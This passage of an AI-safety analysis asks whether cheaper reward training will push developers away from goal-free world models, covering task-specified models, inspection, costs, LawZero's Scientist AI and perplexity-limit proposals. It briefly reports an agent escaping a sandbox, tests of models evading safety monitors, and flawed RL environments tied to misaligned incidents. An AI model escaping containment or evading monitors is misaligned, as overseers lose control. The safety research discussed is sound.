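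These results suggest that a developer should count the independent facts that ordinary prediction misses rather than the tasks, since several tasks may depend on the same few facts, as in the corridor. One overall reward probably won't supply ten missing facts, but ten suitable predictions might. This extrapolates from small artificial environments with linear targets, and a more complicated reward could supply several facts at once. Vakalis only hypothesizes that the information from reconstruction and from extra predictions combines without double counting.

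A few extra predictions can correct a goal-free model's omissions, but they don't free the capacity it uses to predict everything else. In Vakalis's main environment, the distraction could still be read from the latent state even as the model learned more of the relevant variables.

### Letting people list what matters

The head that supplied Vakalis's missing variable predicted that variable rather than a reward, so a developer who knows which variable matters can specify it directly.

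In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) supplied task information through image masks. They marked the relevant objects in one to ten example images, used these to adapt an image-segmentation model, and trained DreamerV3 to reconstruct only the regions that the segmentation model picked out. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks with driving videos in the background, where ordinary DreamerV3 again failed. With perfect masks from the simulator, the agent scored about as well on most tasks as DreamerV3 did without the videos.

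The masks also worked better than learning relevance from reward. TD-MPC2 struggled with the videos, and the masked agent solved a version of cart-pole with rare rewards that none of the earlier methods tested could solve. The masks reduced dependence on reward, but Kim and colleagues' agent still learned from a reward predictor and collected its data while pursuing reward.

In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed reward from the model's loss. Their model, ConfigWM, takes a written description of the task, such as which coloured block to track. An encoder first learns to turn a cluttered image and this description into a representation of the same scene without the clutter. A second network then learns how that representation changes with each action. To act, a planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to a picture of the goal.

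Shen and colleagues tested ConfigWM on three tasks with up to eight moving lookalikes of the target. With eight, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its clean-scene success rate, while goal-free models without a task description kept 42.0%. Both kinds of model trained on equally cluttered scenes. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a little task information can make up for a goal-free model's weakness without a reward. However, the encoder also needed matched pairs of cluttered and clean images, which are easy to make in a simulator but harder to get from a real robot.

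Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, had a model predict answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the gripper will be touching the block, instead of images. For each task, people choose the questions, the desired answers and how much each one counts, and a planner looks for actions likely to produce those answers. Policies that copied an expert had average success rates of 14.4% on one set of simulated robot tasks and 45.3% on another, and this method raised them to 81.6% and 76.0%. It also beat a model that predicted video and then answered questions about it. Running the method takes a lot of computation because the model has 3 billion parameters, and planning by trying many action sequences is too slow on one graphics card.

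A list written by a person can leave out something important. In Kim and colleagues' running-robot task, the mask covered the robot but not the ground, and the agent did worse than DreamerV3 without distractions. They think the agent may have needed the ground to predict contact. When Shen and colleagues gave ConfigWM a description of the wrong object, its success rate fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, barely above the 29.1% achieved by random actions.

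Developers can update the list of variables as tasks change. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes a model that adds variables when a new task needs them. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the robot's instruction determines which variables to track, and the paper notes that the result isn't meant to be a complete world model. Either approach can add a missing variable once a task needs it, but an inspector may be looking for something that no task has needed yet.

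### Which safety claims survive

Safety researchers want a goal-free model because it has no learned goal, covers much of the world, and may be easier to inspect. None of these studies tested safety, so the judgments in the table are inferences from how each design works. The second column shows whether reward or other task information shaped the model through the training loss, the data or the developer's choices.

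| Design | Routes opened | No learned goal | Broad coverage | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGS-WM | All three | Lost | Weakened | No clear benefit |
| AAWM | Data and choices at first, then all three | Doubtful at first, lost after GRPO | Weakened | People can read the training targets |
| Full prediction plus a reward or value head | Loss and choices | Weakened | Mostly survives | Could help locate known variables |
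| Full prediction plus heads for named variables | Choices | Mostly survives | Survives | Could help locate known variables |
| Masked DreamerV3 | All three | Lost | Lost outside the mask | Images show only marked objects |
| ConfigWM | Choices, perhaps data | Mostly survives | Lost outside the description | Images show only described objects |
| Yes/no questions | Choices and data | Mostly survives | Limited to the questions | Answers are readable |

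DGS-WM departs furthest from a goal-free model, because the same network learns both to predict and to pursue reward. Its rule for choosing what to predict could also reinforce the agent's blind spots. When the agent was checking price and contents on a perfume page, the method left the ingredients out of the prediction targets. A buyer with an allergy would need the ingredients, but an agent that never uses them gets little training to predict them. The agent can still read the full page, but it learns to predict less of it.

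AAWM's first stage has no reward in its loss, but it draws on successful runs, and its prompts are designed to elicit facts relevant to the current task. A developer could stop after this stage and check the paragraphs before training on them. Checking would be needed because human reviewers judged that the recorded evidence supported 70% of the paragraphs in a small sample, and a panel of three language models found that it supported 80% in a larger sample.

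Having people list the objects a model should predict avoids a learned reward. Bengio and colleagues treat unequal weights on errors as a preference, so by their strict standard a model that predicts only the listed objects isn't goal-free. But a list that people fix before training doesn't reward the model for changing the world, and anyone can read it.

Inspection could be misleading if the list is short. Shen and colleagues trained a decoder to turn ConfigWM's internal state back into images, which showed the requested block and the goal but not most of the other moving blocks. An inspector who didn't know about the description could mistake such an image for the whole scene.

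Full prediction with extra heads for named variables seems to keep the most of what safety researchers want. The heads can add a missing variable to the world model only if their training errors reach it. Dreamer 4's one-way attention wouldn't keep reward errors out of the world model, but the errors from these heads are about facts such as road wetness. This design still requires the compute for full prediction, and nobody has measured how much of the gap with a reward-trained model it would close.

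## Would the savings push developers away from goal-free models?

Cheaper training for reward probably wouldn't be enough to push most developers of general-purpose AI away from goal-free models. Developers of large video world models still train them mainly to predict, and language-model companies train for prediction first, then add reward. Customer demand for systems that act is a stronger pressure, and it would remain even if both kinds of model cost the same. Policy could help or hurt goal-free models, and one current proposal might hurt them by accident.

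### The argument in four premises

The argument that developers will abandon goal-free models needs four premises:

1. Training for reward saves a lot of money, time or data.
2. The saving applies to products that earn money.
3. If one developer passes up the saving, a rival will take it and win customers.
4. Goal-free models have no advantage that makes up for the saving.

The evidence for a large saving is mixed. On one task with a plain background, removing reward from the world model's loss made little difference, and most of EZ-V2's lead over DreamerV3 seems to come from its search. The saving could be much larger for small models in cluttered scenes. Nobody has measured it for large models.

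A large saving on the world model may also be a small saving on the product. Let R be the cost of a goal-free model divided by the cost of a reward-trained one that performs equally well, and let f be the world model's share of the goal-free product's total cost. Switching to reward training then cuts the total cost by

f × (1 − 1/R)

| World model's share of total cost | R = 1.5 | R = 4 | R = 10 |
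|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 90% | 30% | 68% | 81% |

A company that makes delivery robots also pays for motors, batteries, repairs and staff, so f, the model's share of its total costs, may be low. If f is 10%, making the model ten times cheaper cuts total costs by only 9%. A company that sells access to a large model over the internet spends a much larger share of its money on computing, so the same tenfold saving would cut its total costs by far more.

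Reward training should save the most in products that do one job amid a lot of irrelevant detail, such as an arm that sorts parcels beside a busy conveyor belt. Such products can earn money, so developers may well choose reward training for them. But the safety plans for goal-free models are mostly about general systems that could do serious harm, so the plans would lose little if every parcel-sorting arm used a reward-trained model. Hubinger thinks narrow systems may even have a safety advantage, because they depend less on how their training generalises to new situations.

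### How far a developer can afford to fall behind

If developers are racing each other, saving time could matter more to them than saving money. If a reward-trained run takes t months and a goal-free run takes R times as long on the same hardware, choosing the goal-free model delays the developer by (R − 1)t months. When the reward-trained run takes three months, the delay is six weeks if R is 1.5 and nine months if R is 4.

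Leading developers have recently accepted delays at the lower end of that range. Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, to January, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

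So rivals don't take every advantage. But these pauses were temporary and came at a time of unusual concern about safety, whereas a more expensive design would delay its developer with every new model. A nine-month delay would probably use up most companies' lead.

### What developers build

Most of the systems that large companies have built in 2025 and 2026 don't replace prediction with reward. This suggests that reward training isn't driving out goal-free models.

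| Kind of system | Examples | Main training signal | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General video and latent world models | Meta's V-JEPA 2, DeepMind's Genie, NVIDIA's Cosmos | Predicting video or its latent features | Simulation and robot planning |
| Language world models | Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld | Predicting an environment's response, with a reward for accuracy | Practice for other agents |
| Robot policies | π₀.₅ | Copying experts | Controlling robots |
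| Task-trained planners | TD-MPC2, EZ-V2, EZ-M | Reward, value and the next latent state | Research on games and simulated robots |
| Language models | OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude | Predicting text, then reinforcement learning | Assistants and agents |

The task-trained planners, which come closest to what the argument predicts, are research systems. In robotics, the main competitor to a goal-free world model may be learning from expert demonstrations rather than a reward-trained world model. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) describes such learning as central to scaling up robot policies. A developer who takes that route avoids the cost of any world model.

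Language models show the strongest commercial pull towards reward. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its own index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing alone can't separate the effect of reward from that of longer reasoning.

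These companies still pay to train models for prediction, because reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. They seem to add reward to make the model more capable, and there is little sign that they do it to save on training costs. The result for the safety plans is much the same as if savings were the motive, because the company still turns its predictor into something else before selling it.

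### Expensive experience favours general models

Some developers have a commercial reason to build general world models, because trying an action in their field is slow. Yang points out that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman systems in games, mathematics and coding, where actions can be tried quickly. Robots, however, have to act in real time. An agent that builds machine-learning systems may wait days for one training run to finish, and a laboratory may need months to validate a result.

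Waiting also makes learning less stable. While an agent waits for the result of an action, the developer may update its policy many times, so the result describes what an old policy did. The usual correction weights the result by the ratio

π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

where π_new(a | o) is the probability that the current policy takes action a after observation o, and π_old(a | o) is the probability under the policy that took it. If each update raises the probability by 5%, the ratio reaches about 130 after 100 updates, and one old action can dominate the next update. Common algorithms clip ratios that are far from 1, but then they may learn almost nothing from the delayed result.

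Yang proposes that agents practise mostly inside a world model and use occasional real trials to improve both the agent and the model. The alternatives have drawbacks too, since expert demonstrations are expensive to collect and hand-written simulators differ from reality. A world model also lets a computer-use agent make mistakes in a sandbox, where they can't affect someone's bank account. Most earlier researchers trained a separate model for each task, which Yang considers wasteful because all tasks take place in the same world, under the same physical laws.

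When trials are expensive, reusing them can offset the saving from training for reward. A company can use each recorded trial to improve a general model for every task, and the earlier break-even formula shows how that can repay the model's higher initial cost. But a company with only one job to teach might prefer to train for reward, because learning the job from fewer trials saves more when each trial is expensive.

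Yang's argument doesn't favour systems without goals either. The proposed world model is meant for training agents, and it includes a reward predictor and a model of which tasks people want done. But the reward can stay outside the part that predicts the world, as it did in World Action Planner.

### Pressure to sell systems that act

Gwern's point that customers want results more than advice holds whatever the model costs to train. Even if both kinds of world model cost the same, a commuter who might pay for a forecast of jams on the bridge would probably pay more for a car that drives itself. To sell that car, the developer has to add a policy.

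If training for reward is cheaper, developers have a reason to change the world model's loss. Demand for systems that act doesn't give them that reason, because they can meet it by adding a policy on top of the model. Dreamer 4 did roughly this by training a policy inside a frozen transformer. A developer who faced only that demand could keep a goal-free model and let people inspect it, but the complete product would still pursue a goal.

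Subsidising goal-free training would therefore do little to help Ruthenis's plan, which requires a world model with no agent built on it. It would do more to help plans to inspect the predictive part of an agent.

Demand for systems that act can also indirectly lead developers to train the world model for reward. Once they add a policy to the model, training the two together is an easy way to improve performance. The benefit was small in Dreamer 4, but language-model developers usually change the predictor's weights during reinforcement learning. Even if reward training doesn't save any money, a company that sells agents has to decide whether keeping the predictor frozen is worth the lost performance.

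Scientist AI's guardrail would face a different market because it checks actions that other agents propose. Companies may want more checks as they use more agents, but the price of each check would matter. If the computing for an action costs 1 cent and checking it costs another half a cent, the buyer pays 50% more per action. A bank might pay that to check transfers but not to check every mouse click an agent makes.

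### Hubinger on microscope AI and STEM AI

Hubinger's judgments in 2020 also depended more on what people would use a safe system for than on what it would cost to train. His main worry about microscope AI was its performance, but he saw two ways it might still compete. Customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, for example because people find it easier to negotiate with another human. People could also use what they learned from the predictor to safely build other systems for jobs that microscope AI can't do, such as fine motor control.

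Hubinger was also unsure whether developers can separate modelling from optimisation. A world model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to search for that action internally. Developers could block such questions to keep the model safe, but many customers would want to ask them, so the model could be harder to sell.

Hubinger's proposal for STEM AI addresses a different danger, deception. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it considers nothing else. A system that doesn't model humans should be worse at deceiving them. STEM AI isn't necessarily goal-free, since Hubinger allows a version that optimises, as long as it doesn't choose its outputs for their later consequences.

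Hubinger thought the cost of training STEM AI would depend on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with problems in other areas. He considered STEM AI's limited range one of the biggest obstacles to its performing competitively. But he also thought that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything produced by other forms of advanced AI. The developer could then afford to invest heavily in making broader systems safe. STEM AI couldn't help with that work, which requires thinking about humans, and its discoveries might make dangerous AI easier to build.

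AI has since done very well at mathematics, but much of the progress came from training on reward. Yang credits reinforcement learning with superhuman performance in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. A STEM AI company that refused to train on reward would give up the method where it works best. Experimental science may be a better market for a goal-free model, because each trial is expensive and good predictions can replace some trials.

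### Who pays for non-agentic AI

Governments now fund LawZero, a non-profit that is building a non-agentic system on a substantial scale. Bengio launched it in June 2025 to develop the system, called Scientist AI. According to its website, LawZero aims to speed up scientific discovery, oversee agents, and improve people's understanding of AI risks. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

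LawZero was still developing the system in 2026. In July it released a mathematical framework for Scientist AI's safety, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. At 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the maximum is about US$214 million, or seven times what LawZero had at launch.

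By a rough calculation, that money could fund one final training run of 10²⁶ operations, but LawZero also has to pay its researchers and run many smaller experiments first. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. An H100 graphics card running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours for 10²⁶ operations, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour.

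LawZero is a non-profit partly to protect its safety work from market pressure. Its funding shows that a developer of non-agentic AI can get substantial resources without first winning customers, but it is weak evidence that companies would choose such a system if they had to pay for it themselves.

### A limit on how well models predict

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that could make goal-free models less competitive. Pachocki argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) describes the plan as industry-wide in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

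A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure. According to Constantin, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

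Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and supported shared measures, but saw three problems with a limit on pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 sets them out in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026):

- Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.
- A lab could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
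- If the limit applies only to pretraining, labs will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic has faced that risk. It uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first problem. The table lists the losses and capability scores that Faisal gives for them and applies an invented loss limit of 0.88. Lower loss means better prediction, so a model breaks the limit if its loss is below 0.88.

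| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which is more capable.

The limit would hurt a goal-free developer more than its rivals, because better prediction is the main way to improve a goal-free model. Suppose a customer needs a score of 140, and the best predictor within the limit reaches 130. A rival can make up the other 10 points with reinforcement learning, but the goal-free developer would need a lower loss than the limit allows. Before the limit, the goal-free model might have cost one and a half times as much as the rival's to reach 140. Afterwards, the developer couldn't reach 140 at any price unless it found an improvement that didn't lower the loss.

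The limit would slow reward-trained models too, since a weaker predictor is a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. The more labs can improve a fixed predictor through reinforcement learning, the more the limit favours reward-trained models. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that labs can improve one a lot. They might even choose smaller predictors and train them more heavily on reward. As Lorica notes, they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, some of which might later help goal-free models.

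Scientist AI might gradually become less able to recognise a harmful plan if the limit stopped its predictor from improving while the agents it checks kept improving through reward.

A text-based limit wouldn't automatically cover video models for robots. It would be hard to apply fairly even to language models. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that scores also depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, so the same score can mean different things for different model families.

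### Rules, subsidies and agreements that could help

Kaplan would use other measures alongside pretraining loss. Faisal lists a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the labs would check the results. None of these proposals was designed to help goal-free models, so the effects in the table are inferences.

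| Policy | Likely effect on the relative cost of goal-free models |
|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss alone | Raises it |
| Limit on capability after all training | Roughly neutral |
| Tests of whether a model can evade monitors | Lowers it if goal-free models pass more easily |
| Waiting period before new models help with AI research | Roughly neutral if it covers both kinds of model |
| Required checks on reinforcement learning environments | Lowers it slightly |
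| Public funding for goal-free models | Lowers it for whoever receives the money or the model |
| Required independent guardrails for agents | Creates demand for systems such as Scientist AI |

A capability limit of 145, for example, would stop o3 and allow GPT-4.5, reversing the result of the loss limit. Under this rule, a lab would gain nothing by moving effort from prediction to reward. Linford reports that the waiting period comes from Anthropic, which asked Congress to consider 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model is used to improve future ones. If the rule covered every model used in AI research, the same wait would apply to a predictor that researchers consult as to an agent.

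Regulators could also keep a loss limit but exempt developers who never train their predictor to act. Altman and Brockman want labs to show adequate safeguards before crossing a threshold, and the developer of a goal-free model might be able to do that sooner. The exemption would be risky because anyone who obtained the predictor could add reinforcement learning later. It would need strict security for the model's weights and regular checks on how the developer used them.

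Checks on reinforcement learning environments would make developers pay for some of the risks of reward training, but they might not add much to its cost. If a lab had 5,000 environments and each check cost $5,000, the total would be $25 million, less than a fifth of the $140 million estimated above for a large training run.

A subsidy could have a bigger effect. To make a company indifferent between the two designs, a government would have to pay

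(R − 1) × C

where C is the cost of the reward-trained model. With C at $140 million, the subsidy is $70 million when R is 1.5 and $420 million when R is 4. A fund the size of LawZero's could cover the difference for one such model as long as R stayed below about 2.5.

The money would go further if a public body built one goal-free model and let many developers use it. Developers would get the model free and pay only to adapt it to each task, so they would save money from the first task if adapting it cost less than training a separate model for reward. But some users would probably turn the shared model into agents, so the public body would have to decide whether to allow that.

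A cautious developer may fear that rivals will take any saving it gives up. Agreements between developers address this fear, which is why Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* points out that getting every frontier developer to agree will be difficult. To protect goal-free developers, an agreement would also have to cover reinforcement learning, since labs that limited only prediction could still compete by training models for reward.
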